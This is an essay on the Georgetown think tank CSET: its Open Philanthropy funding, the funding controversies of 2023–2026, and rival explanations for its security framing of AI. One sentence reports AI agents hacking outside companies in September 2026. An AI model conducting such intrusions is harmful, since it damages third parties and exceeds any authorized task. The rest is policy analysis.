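CSET usually offers policy options without campaigning for them. Its researchers describe what a change would do and answer questions about it. At Congress's request, they advised on provisions of three annual defense and intelligence bills that became law between 2020 and 2021. They also recommended measures for the CHIPS for America Act, which supported domestic chip manufacturing.

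Some of CSET researchers' ideas appeared under both President Biden and President Trump. In 2023 Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of CSET identified more than 160 American investors in Chinese AI companies and called for more detailed data. CSET said Biden's later order on such investments reflected some of the same policies. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in 2025, Owen Daniels of CSET told the BBC that parts of it were promising and matched the center's earlier recommendations. CSET invited Alan Estevez, who had run export controls under Biden, to give the keynote at its spring symposium that year. A few months later Moolenaar, a Republican, spoke at its China conference.

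CSET still takes sides on policy. It states in its funding policy that "we do not advocate for policies," but it announced the 2019 immigration report under the headline *Restrictive Immigration Policies Threaten U.S. AI Sector*. It later told the Department of Homeland Security that a proposed student-visa rule would probably harm national security more than help it. In 2025 three of its analysts wrote in The Hill that Congress would "shoot itself in the foot" by stopping states from regulating AI. In August 2026 Sam Bresnick of CSET criticized the Trump administration's AI strategy in Barron's for giving China an advantage. Most readers would call this advocacy. It is nonpartisan only in the narrower sense that the arguments rest on evidence about security rather than party loyalty.

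CSET also can't control who uses its work. In February 2020, *America's Artificial Intelligence at Risk* (Peak 2020) called the center's immigration research a "landmark report" and used it to argue against the Trump White House's plan to end Optional Practical Training. An official who supported the plan might have counted CSET among its opponents, however careful CSET's authors had been. Accounts of CSET's influence on both administrations come mostly from CSET, which wants donors and officials to think well of it. Its record did not prevent later accusations of partisan influence.

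Republicans and Democrats largely agree that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI, and a center that takes its questions from officials will tend to adopt that assumption, so even perfect balance between the parties would not make CSET neutral. CSET's staff have sometimes resisted this assumption. Toner warned in 2019 that trying to keep AI inside the country's borders would drive the best researchers abroad. She also told Wiblin and Harris that China's surveillance of its own people was deeply troubling, but she had not yet heard a convincing argument that it threatened American security, although many people she worked with in Washington thought it did.

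## When the funding became a public issue

Open Philanthropy had been publicly known as CSET's main donor for more than four years before Politico made the funding part of a scandal in October 2023. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a network of fellows, researchers and think tanks that urged officials to worry about AI systems powerful enough to threaten human survival. Congress was then considering its first major AI laws. Critics told Bordelon that the network would draw lawmakers' attention to distant dangers and away from AI systems already in use that discriminated against people, spread false information and invaded their privacy.

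### Politico's network

Most of the story concerned the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. By the fall of 2023, three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, and so did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments or at think tanks, including CSET.

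Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby using a friendly foundation to pay for foreign-policy experts in congressional offices.

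Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no particular policies and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. An applicant would probably have concluded that an interest in these risks helped but wasn't required.

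Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, and that some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. It also reported that Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programs had both worked at CSET. Apart from the money, their work at CSET is the strongest link between CSET and the network that Bordelon described.

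The critics believed Congress has little patience for technology, so they feared it would neglect present harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Biden White House's principles on AI, said there was a sense that "we get one shot" before lawmakers stop paying attention. If so, a hearing about rogue superintelligence would take the place of one about hiring software that rejects qualified applicants. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought a focus on speculative dangers would produce "fundamentally inappropriate" policies.

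Bordelon described CSET in the story as one of several think tanks that Open Philanthropy supported. He wrote that the foundation funded it almost entirely, which was close to the truth, and that CSET's experts had testified about existential risk. Tessa Baker, speaking for CSET, acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor but said the center kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research projects and recommendations. She added that some of its researchers had emphasized AI's real-world harms.

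The evidence about CSET's output favors Baker. Bordelon's example of the network at work was that Murdick had testified about long-term risks alongside Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher Bordelon called a well-known effective altruist. Both did testify, and Open Philanthropy had funded both of their employers, but Murdick played down the threats from superintelligence and from chatbots that might help start pandemics. Alstott's testimony was more alarming, and it was part of the evidence that Senator Mitt Romney said underscored the fright in his soul. Two months earlier, CSET had published its framework for classifying the harms that AI was already doing.

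The best evidence of people working quietly together concerned RAND, and Bordelon reported nothing comparable about CSET. In April 2023 Alstott emailed several members of another philanthropic network a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the email's recipients to keep the proposal and his name off the public internet. RAND said he wanted privacy because the draft wasn't final.

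Within days, the charge spread to a Fortune newsletter, where Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. "Covertly" was wrong for the grants to CSET, at least, since both Open Philanthropy and Georgetown had announced the first one.

Politico returned to the subject that December in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, where critics called effective altruism a cult and an unnamed biosecurity researcher described "an epic infiltration." Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, replied that people had also mocked its early work on pandemics as speculative until COVID arrived. He said that experts disagreed about AI risk and that the arguments deserved to be heard.

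The December article also reported an accusation about a grantee, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said her superiors there had repeatedly pressed staff to focus on global catastrophic biological risks, explaining that this would help win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The center denied that its work was directed toward existential threats and said its interest in large-scale biological threats long predated the foundation's money.

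If Connell was right, a funder can change a center's research without giving an order, because managers guess what the funder wants. A similar account from inside CSET would be serious evidence against Baker's claim. Bordelon's October article quotes no one giving such an account, and Puglisi, who later had a grievance against CSET and the chance to air it at a congressional hearing, blamed the university instead.

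### The OpenAI board and a paper on signals

Five weeks after Bordelon's first article, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Toner was one of the directors who voted to remove him. Most of the staff threatened to quit, Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

One of the quarrels before the firing was over a CSET paper, *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner had published that October with her colleagues Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper discusses costly signals, an idea from the study of deterrence. These are statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if they turn out to be insincere. A government that privately promises to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons loses little by breaking the promise. It loses more if it has also told its voters and allies, so its rivals have better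 reason to believe it.

Toner and her colleagues applied the idea to AI companies. They wrote that OpenAI had tried to show caution by publishing the risks it found in GPT-4, but that its earlier release of ChatGPT had set off a rush among competitors. Anthropic, they argued, had made its safety promises easier to believe by holding back its own chatbot, Claude, and giving up a lead.

According to The New York Times, Altman complained to Toner that, while federal regulators were investigating OpenAI, the paper criticized the company and praised a rival. Toner defended it as an academic analysis. She later said Altman had responded by lying to other directors to try to get her off the board.

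Many commentators blamed effective altruism for the firing, since Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, both had ties to the movement. Toner denied that the board had wanted to slow OpenAI down and said it had acted because it could no longer supervise the company effectively. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused the firing, not a dispute about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in hearing that its products weren't the problem, but Toner agreed with the firm on this point.

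The episode nevertheless tied CSET to effective altruism more publicly than a list of grants could. Toner, a CSET director who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, was now famous for helping to fire the head of the world's best-known AI company. Her paper had also praised Anthropic, in which Moskovitz owned shares. His shares are a poor explanation for the paper, though, because Toner sat on the board of Anthropic's main rival and the praise hurt her position there.

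### Senator Cruz and the personnel law

By the end of 2023, members of Congress were also asking about Open Philanthropy's money, though their questions were mostly about RAND. The foundation had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and RAND's senior staff had contributed heavily to President Biden's executive order on AI. A congressional committee raised concerns about the federal standards agency's plan to work with RAND on AI safety research, Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

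Critics went after RAND because it had helped write a specific policy that many of them disliked. CSET had received more than six times as much as RAND from the same foundation and depended on it far more, so it would have been the obvious target if critics had cared mainly about a single donor's control over a think tank.

In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee and a strong critic of the funding, wrote to four federal agencies to ask who had carried out Biden's order. He gave them until July 15 to answer, according to Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024).

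His questions were about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments. An assignment normally lasts up to two years and can be extended for up to two more. The agency and the specialist's employer agree on whether the employer pays the salary, the agency reimburses it, or they split it. Federal conflict-of-interest laws apply to the specialist regardless of who pays.

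Cruz explained his reasoning in the letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The White House said in April that agencies had finished every action due within 180 days of the order, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done the rest of the work. He cited press reports, including Bordelon's, that Moskovitz and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt were paying for such staff. He concluded that large AI companies were in effect shaping the administration's policy from the inside.

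Two steps in Cruz's argument are weak. Agencies could have given the work to employees they already had, as Cruz acknowledged, and the letter has no count of borrowed staff. He also treated a foundation as if it were an AI company. Moskovitz held shares in an AI company but did not run one. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, made this worse by calling the fellows "Big-Tech funded."

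Cruz's complaint about secrecy was better supported. Agencies did not have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office. In 2022, Congress's auditors had praised the law's flexibility but found that the personnel office did not know how often anyone used it. The public had no list of which think tanks had staff in the White House.

Neither the letter to the Commerce Department nor the press release mentions CSET. Cruz did write to CSET's founding director, Matheny, that September, but in Matheny's new role as head of RAND. He asked Matheny to explain RAND's part in drafting the executive order and to identify everyone at RAND who had worked for the government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Later that year Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups trying to influence American AI policy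 should have registered as foreign agents. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit.

### The Buchanan documents

A case that did involve CSET came to light in April 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), based on documents the outlet had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, reported that Matheny, while serving in the White House, had used the personnel law to bring in Ben Buchanan, who was then running CyberAI, CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan went on to become one of the main architects of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

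The Examiner charged that people with links to an investor in Anthropic had gone into government and made a policy that the company wanted. Open Philanthropy paid for nearly all of CSET, and Moskovitz paid for most of Open Philanthropy. He had also invested in Anthropic in early 2021, about when Matheny and Buchanan entered the government. Anthropic later supported the chip restrictions and asked the Trump administration to keep them.

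The documents weaken the part of the charge about Buchanan's pay. Georgetown continued to pay his salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, so taxpayers bore the cost. Cruz was worried about a different arrangement, in which a donor supplies an official at no cost to the agency. Even before Buchanan left CSET, his project had its own large grant from the Hewlett Foundation, so Moskovitz was not its only funder.

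CSET made computer chips a priority in 2019, two years before Anthropic raised its first money, which weakens the case for a link between the two. Anthropic supported the policy in 2025, but many people in both parties had wanted it for reasons unrelated to the company.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had worked his whole career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. He said he had followed all the legal and ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House ..." He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

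The Examiner cautioned that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to CSET did not prove that the think tank or its donors had dictated their views. Donors often support people who already agree with them. The article added that some say this still gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy.

This is a more serious worry than secret orders. Suppose a hundred young scholars study chip exports, and half of them favor restrictions. A foundation hires ten from that half and gives them five years to write. When a new administration looks for people who have published on chip exports, most of those it finds will favor restrictions, even though all of them are sincere and nobody has told them what to think. So Buchanan's honesty would not answer the complaint. But he fits the example badly, because he was already a Georgetown professor writing about cybersecurity before CSET existed, and the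 White House could have found him there.

### Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic

Critics who called Moskovitz an effective altruist were saying that he spent money on his unusual beliefs. Because he owned shares in Anthropic, they could also say that he would profit from those beliefs. Voters who have never heard of longtermism can understand the accusation that a man is paying for research that raises the value of his investments.

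Bordelon had already made the connection in 2023. Moskovitz had taken part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic two years earlier. Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser, who had announced the first CSET grant, was on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In September 2023, more than two years after he left CSET, Matheny had joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

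Raji explained how the shares might matter. If Congress required a license to build advanced AI, only some companies could afford to comply, and a rule that its supporters justified by safety would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the rules would burden precisely the richest companies, because small firms build less dangerous systems and would be exempt. How far each is right depends on where the law draws the line. A start-up with a modest model might never need a license, but it would need one as soon as it tried to challenge Anthropic at the top of the market. (Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing, which is awkward for the theory that the company was behind it.)

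The charge would apply to CSET only if someone there had pushed for rules that helped Anthropic. Bordelon named Matheny and Alstott at RAND and Paul Scharre at the Center for a New American Security as supporters of licensing, but nobody then at CSET. The chip restrictions fit the charge better, since they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but CSET was interested in them before Anthropic was founded.

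Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would go back into his philanthropy, and that both his investment and his donations were meant to make transformative AI safer. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The stake was less than 3% of the nearly $19 billion fortune Politico had reported in 2023. He was already giving away billions, so he had little reason to build a network of think tanks for the sake of that sum.

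The transfer dealt with personal gain but left another conflict of interest, because a charity that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when their price rises. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, wrote that the field's next large supply of money depended on AI companies selling shares to the public. The funds for a future CSET grant could then depend partly on the success of companies that CSET's researchers study. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI.

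### The attacks of September 2026

The Trump administration made the opposite complaint, that effective altruists wanted to hold AI back. In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside companies, the heads of several leading AI developers called for slower development. Trump dismissed the fear of AI as a hoax. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and its under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian." David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organizations with ties to the movement. Scribner (2026) collected these remarks in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

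Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth soon joined in, accusing the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to make the military submit, as quoted in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy on social media. A Trump political adviser then claimed, in a memo that circulated in the White House, that the movement put "shrimp over families" and had "built the AI-doom pipeline." Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo, reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that it named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the builders of the network.

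Conservative publications covered the funding. In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) wrote that Anthropic's allies were paying for the warnings about AI. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a student publication, Wang (2026) alleged a premeditated campaign by philanthropies, research groups and political committees to win support for a government-ordered slowdown.

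Effective altruists and their supporters replied that the critics had misunderstood them. Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped launch the movement, wrote in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) that its members had directed $1.4 billion to charities that GiveWell expected to save more than 340,000 lives. Anthropic's leaders had long taken a different approach. Daniela Amodei, for example, said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism".

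None of the officials named CSET in these remarks, and Scribner did not mention it in the survey of the attacks. Curi and Caputo quoted only parts of the memo, so CSET could appear elsewhere in it. But if officials had wanted to use CSET as an example, they could easily have found material. Its main donor had once said he was giving $20 million to help defeat Trump, its new director had worked for that donor's foundation, and the Washington Examiner had published the Buchanan documents only five months earlier.

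One explanation is that CSET's reputation as a security think tank protected it. "Americanism, not effective altruism" would be an odd criticism of people who study what the Chinese army buys. CSET had also recently complained that the government approves military software too slowly, which is close to the Pentagon's own view.

It is at least as likely that nobody considered CSET worth attacking. The administration had fallen out with Anthropic earlier in the year, the midterm elections were approaching, and Amodei was a famous billionaire who had asked for AI to slow down. Most voters have never heard of CSET. The same officials would probably have ignored an equally obscure think tank with the same funding and a much more alarming message. Their silence therefore shows that CSET was not a useful target in September 2026, but it is only weak evidence that they saw the center as separate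 from the movement.

### What the criticism cost CSET

CSET suffered little visible damage. Republican-led committees kept inviting its analysts after Bordelon's first article. In September 2024, less than a year after the OpenAI crisis, Toner testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about what she had learned on OpenAI's board. If anything, the crisis seems to have brought her more invitations, and CSET still made her its director and found new donors.

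Republicans such as John Moolenaar also continued to listen to CSET, though they had reason to distrust its funder. A Republican staffer might think effective altruism is ridiculous and still need to know which Chinese companies sell AI to China's army, a subject CSET had studied in detail.

After the press had taken up the subject of CSET's funding, the center's donor list no longer showed how much more Open Philanthropy gave than the other donors. The change may be a sign of discomfort, or CSET may simply have wanted a shorter list. Either way, it made CSET's dependence on one donor harder to see when the center was already under suspicion for it.

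Public evidence of this kind is biased toward good news, because CSET announces when a committee invites its analysts but committees don't disclose whom they decided not to invite. Cruz's staff or a skeptical Pentagon office may have stopped contacting CSET years ago without anyone outside noticing. Public evidence also can't show how many more invitations CSET would have received with a less controversial donor.

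The attacks of 2026 could do more harm than the earlier ones because they came from CSET's own readers. The Defense Department is one of the main audiences for CSET's research, and its secretary has denounced the movement that CSET's largest donor supports. An analyst there who wants to cite a CSET report is now safer citing a government database or another think tank's paper for the same fact.

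## Testing the explanations for the distance

The officials who attacked effective altruism in 2026 assumed that people who take the movement's money serve its purposes. CSET's reports on what the Chinese army buys seem to refute that, but an organization carefully hiding its service to the movement would publish such reports too. To choose between these readings, it helps to work out in advance what evidence would favor each.

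### Four explanations

CSET's leaders may have shared Open Philanthropy's aims and presented them as security questions because officials would not have listened otherwise. Or they may have had their own aims. A former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, for example, could keep studying it without sharing the funder's reasons.

Other possible explanations start with the funder. Open Philanthropy may have wanted officials to get good advice and not cared about the advisers' motives. Or it may have picked founders who already agreed with it, and so not needed to tell them anything.

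| Explanation | What we should expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation: CSET shared the funder's aims and put them in security terms | Leaders who sound more worried among friends than in Washington; more talk of catastrophe once officials accept it | Leaders who play down the funder's fears to people ready to hear them; years of work that doesn't help the funder's aims |
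| Own aims: CSET's people cared about security for its own sake | Staff who worked on security before the grant; projects the funder would not have picked | Researchers who describe security work as a means to something else; an agenda that follows the funder's changes of mind |
| Useful advice: the funder needed no shared motive | Money without conditions on topics; support for people who doubt that AI will transform the world | Tests of belief; money withdrawn after an unwelcome finding |
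| Prior agreement: the funder picked people who already shared its views | Founders who held those views before the grant; no record of instructions | A staff that mostly disagrees with the funder; founders who changed their minds after the money came |

All four explanations could be true at once. The foundation could have picked a director who agreed with it, and he could have described their shared worries in the language of defense. He could then have hired analysts who had never thought about human extinction, and the foundation could have been content because the analysts gave good advice.

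Some of the best-known facts about CSET therefore do little to distinguish between the four explanations. Open Philanthropy gave CSET general support and is not known to have given it any instructions, and both facts fit all four explanations.

### What people said about their motives

About a year and a half before CSET opened, Matheny (2017) told an audience of effective altruists how he had ended up in government. He had been working on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV when, in 2002, scientists built a poliovirus from scratch. He feared that somebody would do the same with smallpox or the 1918 influenza, so he turned to defenses against engineered diseases. That work led him to the Future of Humanity Institute. There he decided that others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, were better at the research than he was and that he could do more by getting money to them, which he said was "why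 I joined government."

He urged his listeners to follow him. Fairly junior people in the White House budget office, he pointed out, have a say in decisions worth billions of dollars. Even a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision is worth a great deal in expectation:

0.10 × $10 billion = $1 billion.

The sum leaves out the chance that the work might make the decision worse, which troubled Open Philanthropy. Matheny also mentioned think tanks as a way to influence government from outside.

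By his own account, even before CSET existed, Matheny saw a security career as a way to reduce catastrophic risks. This is strong evidence that the foundation picked a founder who already agreed with it, but weaker evidence that he disguised anything. He sounded more worried in his 2017 talk than at CSET's launch, when he joked about digital Flubber, but he gave the 2017 talk openly while running an intelligence research agency. He was also recruiting, so he had reason to dwell on the motives he shared with his audience.

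Other officials also already worked on some of the risks that worried Matheny. He listed Pentagon offices that dealt with nuclear accidents and biological weapons, and he called the Office of Net Assessment, which studies threats decades away, one of the most important in government. People there did not need to be shielded from the idea of a catastrophe because thinking about such threats was already part of their work.

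Toner's reasons are harder to classify. She told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that the national-security side of AI policy had seemed important and "relatively concrete and tractable." Effective altruists use importance and tractability to compare causes, so she may have chosen security as a member of the movement would, though both words are also in ordinary use. Choosing it that way wouldn't make her interest in it less real.

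Toner also thought that people who brought slightly different considerations to a decision could change it, which was the point of her story about Robert Kennedy and the missile crisis. This is a mild version of the presentation explanation, in which the newcomer learns how officials talk and then raises a concern they might have missed. But she rejected grand plans that depend on many people each doing their part, and she didn't want CSET to bring about one coordinated government strategy for AI. She hoped its work would improve actions that agencies were going to take anyway.

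In the same interview she said that handling new technologies well could make unintended wars less likely. Her example was the railway mobilizations of 1914, though she admitted she hadn't checked the history. Open Philanthropy had given much the same reason for funding CSET.

In 2025 Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, told the podcaster Nathan Labenz that she had gone into AI because she expected a huge transformation, probably in her lifetime, and wanted to help it go better. She said her reason was never that AI was "definitely gonna kill us." When she started, around 2016, she thought very advanced AI within a couple of decades was plausible enough to prepare for.

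This changes the significance of her remark about weekend reading. By 2019 she had taken the idea seriously for about three years, yet it had no place in her day job. CSET's agenda did not match her beliefs and was closer to what Washington wanted to hear. This mismatch is probably the best single piece of evidence for the presentation explanation, although CSET's focus on near-term decisions could have led to the same agenda even if every official had shared her view. She discussed the mismatch openly on a podcast.

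Matheny and Toner are poor guides to what their colleagues wanted. They had closer ties to effective altruism than most of CSET's staff, and they explained their motives to audiences interested in the movement. Retired intelligence analysts seldom have to explain why they work on national security. Other staff members' statements, such as Buchanan's about his career and Murdick's to the Senate, sound more conventional, and Toner said that most of the team were not AGI-pilled.

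The funder's side is clearer. Luke Muehlhauser announced the first CSET grant and wrote the foundation's 2020 policy of supporting useful work by people with no interest in transformative AI. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, posted under his username on the effective altruism forum, he wrote that he had personally believed since 2010 that superintelligence, if built under anything like current conditions, would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He added that he was less sure once he took other people's opinions into account.

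So a man with that fear helped to fund a center whose second director told Congress the danger was nebulous. If Muehlhauser had needed grantees to share his beliefs, CSET under Murdick would have been a strange choice. (The foundation's last known grants to CSET came before that testimony, though, so they can't show how it reacted.)

Muehlhauser was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had suggested that effective altruists use milder language largely because of what they can say in polite company. Muehlhauser thought they mainly differed over how confident anyone could be about technologies that nobody yet understood. He also thought that people who held Yudkowsky's view should argue for it loudly. But he credited most of the concrete progress on worst-case risks to dozens of people who had worked for years "mostly behind-the-scenes,"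 many of them influenced by earlier writing about AI risk. He didn't name CSET, but the presentation explanation describes this sort of work.

### Departures from the expected line

Toner repeatedly contradicted hawks on China, which CSET's staff should rarely have done if the center had simply adopted the security establishment's opinions. Her remarks in a 2019 interview were a little narrower than its show notes, which list a discussion of why talk of an AI arms race was premature. She agreed with Wiblin that it was odd to emphasize an arms race in a technology that companies mostly used to recommend videos and music. What she called premature was treating AI weapons as the core of the subject. The systems of the time broke easily, and a battlefield is full of people trying to fool them.

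Toner preferred to compare AI to electricity. One can count a country's nuclear weapons, but it makes little sense to ask who will "get" electricity first, because what matters is how widely and well people use it. She also doubted the popular claim that China's huge supply of personal data gave it a military advantage. A record of what people buy online does not help an army read satellite images, and she thought the United States was far ahead in that area. She conceded that Americans had underestimated China's military progress before and that armies are supposed to be paranoid.

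Her position changed little in six years. In September 2025 she told Wiblin that the two countries were competing in AI but not clearly racing. A race has a finish line, and the first to cross it wins. AI might have one if the first system able to improve itself pulled ahead of all the others for good. If AI instead spreads gradually through many uses, a country that is slightly behind at a given moment hasn't lost anything permanent. Toner thought it risky to assume a race, because the assumption makes some trade-offs look obviously right when they aren't.

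None of this distinguishes between the explanations very well. An honest analyst could have reached these conclusions from the evidence, but someone who feared an arms race would also have had good reason to calm Washington down.

Immigration is a better test. Toner recalled that when CSET began, people in Washington generally thought skilled immigration was good for the economy but only a risk to national security, because foreign researchers might steal secrets or take their training home. CSET's early work looked for security benefits. She said immigrants made up at least 30% to 40% of many groups of American technology workers and about half the founders of top start-ups. China has far more people to draw on at home, but the United States can recruit from the whole world. Hawks who wanted tighter restrictions would have disliked this argument for immigration, and the project did little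 to address the funder's fears.

Some effective altruists complained that CSET had strayed. A comment in the forum thread *agrippa's shortform* called a CSET report disappointing because it assumed that progress in AI was desirable and never mentioned existential risk. All its recommendations were meant to sustain or speed up that progress, the commenter wrote, although Open Philanthropy had given CSET more than $50 million. But the charity adviser Founders Pledge recommended CSET as one of four organizations in its report on safeguarding the long-term future, according to the EA Forum's wiki entry *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Founders Pledge must have thought that CSET's work would help with distant risks even when its reports didn't mention them.

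Toner has also disagreed with people in AI safety about policy. Some of them want only a few developers to build the most powerful systems, because a small group is easier to regulate and can more easily agree to slow down. Toner told Wiblin that she saw the logic but feared what would happen next, since small groups with enormous power have rarely served everyone else well. She didn't think spreading the technology as widely as possible was the answer either, and said she didn't know how to find a middle way.

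She is also skeptical of relying on nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep dangerous AI abilities from spreading. Her alternative starts from what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of an ability, usually at great expense, and the point when almost anyone can afford it. If a leading company shows that its model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and cheap models can do the same two years later, hospitals have those two years to repair their systems. This buffer would do little to reassure someone who expected the first such model to cause an irreversible disaster.

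These are real disagreements, but it isn't obvious whom Toner was disagreeing with. In a post quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, the physicist Max Tegmark divides people in AI safety into those who want their own company or country to reach superintelligence first and those who don't want anyone to race there. Almost any position on China would offend one of those groups. Open Philanthropy had also said that it didn't know whether tighter regulation or faster progress would do more good, so CSET could hardly defy it on that question. It would be a clearer sign of independence if CSET recommended something the foundation plainly considered dangerous and the foundation renewed its support anyway, but there is no known case of this.

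### Other organizations with the same donor

Open Philanthropy also supported the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, and two organizations that already had reputations in security, the Center for a New American Security and the RAND Corporation. Open Philanthropy's grant page *AI Standards Lab* lists a related grant of $600,000 over three years for GovAI's general work. The Center for a New American Security received $24,350 to plan possible projects on AI governance, and RAND received more than $15 million in 2023. These figures are for individual grants or single years, so they don't show each organization's total.

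| Organization | Main source of its standing | How it approaches advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Academic research on AI governance | Speaks openly of long-run risks |
| CSET | Georgetown and former officials | Rarely discussed long-run risks at first; more work on frontier AI since 2025 |
| Center for a New American Security | Defense policy in Washington | Accidents and competition between states, as in Danzig's report |
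| RAND | Nuclear strategy since the early Cold War | Has taken up AGI as a research subject |

GovAI is the most useful comparison because Open Philanthropy's funding didn't stop GovAI's researchers from discussing the long run. So whatever kept CSET quiet about extinction was not a general rule that Open Philanthropy imposed on its grantees. The funding also didn't make every grantee talk like an effective altruist.

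The comparison can't show much more than that, because the two organizations differ in almost everything else. Toner, who had been affiliated with GovAI while she lived in Beijing, called CSET the obvious place for people interested in American national security and said GovAI took a broader, more global view. Open Philanthropy also wanted different things from them. It cited GovAI as an example of research into how AI might develop and which policies would improve the outcome, whereas it paid CSET to advise governments. The difference in language could come from the founders, the audience or the purpose of the grants, and one pair of organizations isn't enough to separate these causes.

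Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, by contrast, wrote about AI in terms of defense because defense was already their subject. CSET may use similar vocabulary for the same reason. But a group that wanted to pass for a defense think tank would also have copied that vocabulary, so the similarity is only weak evidence for this explanation.

In 2025 Toner told ChinaTalk that she was glad RAND was now researching AGI, which CSET had mostly left alone. Matheny, CSET's first director, was by then the head of RAND. CSET may have had to protect its credibility as a young center, while RAND, which had advised the Pentagon for decades, could study a strange idea with less risk. That would support the presentation explanation. But Matheny moved to RAND as AI was improving rapidly and officials in Washington were starting to pay attention, and RAND is much larger than CSET, with room for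 more subjects. He might also have taken up AGI research at Georgetown if he had stayed.

Isolating the donor's influence would require comparing CSET with a second center that opened in Washington in 2019 with similar staff but a donor who had never worried about AI catastrophe. If that center had chosen the same subjects as CSET, Open Philanthropy's beliefs would look much less important.

Even that comparison would miss the people whom a donor never funds. Muehlhauser acknowledged on the forum that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy. He added that the limits were fuzzy and that his team sent such projects to other donors. He wrote this years after the large grants to CSET, so it is weak evidence of how the foundation chose CSET's founders. But it is a small example of the donor selection raised by the Buchanan case.

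### Does security framing feed the rivalry?

Some people who worry about AI object that security framing makes the danger worse, whatever the motive for it. They argue that when an analyst tries to get American officials to take AI seriously by telling them that China does, the officials conclude that the United States must move faster. That leaves American developers less time for safety testing. Chinese officials see this and tell their own developers to move faster too. Open Philanthropy feared this kind of arms race when it founded CSET.

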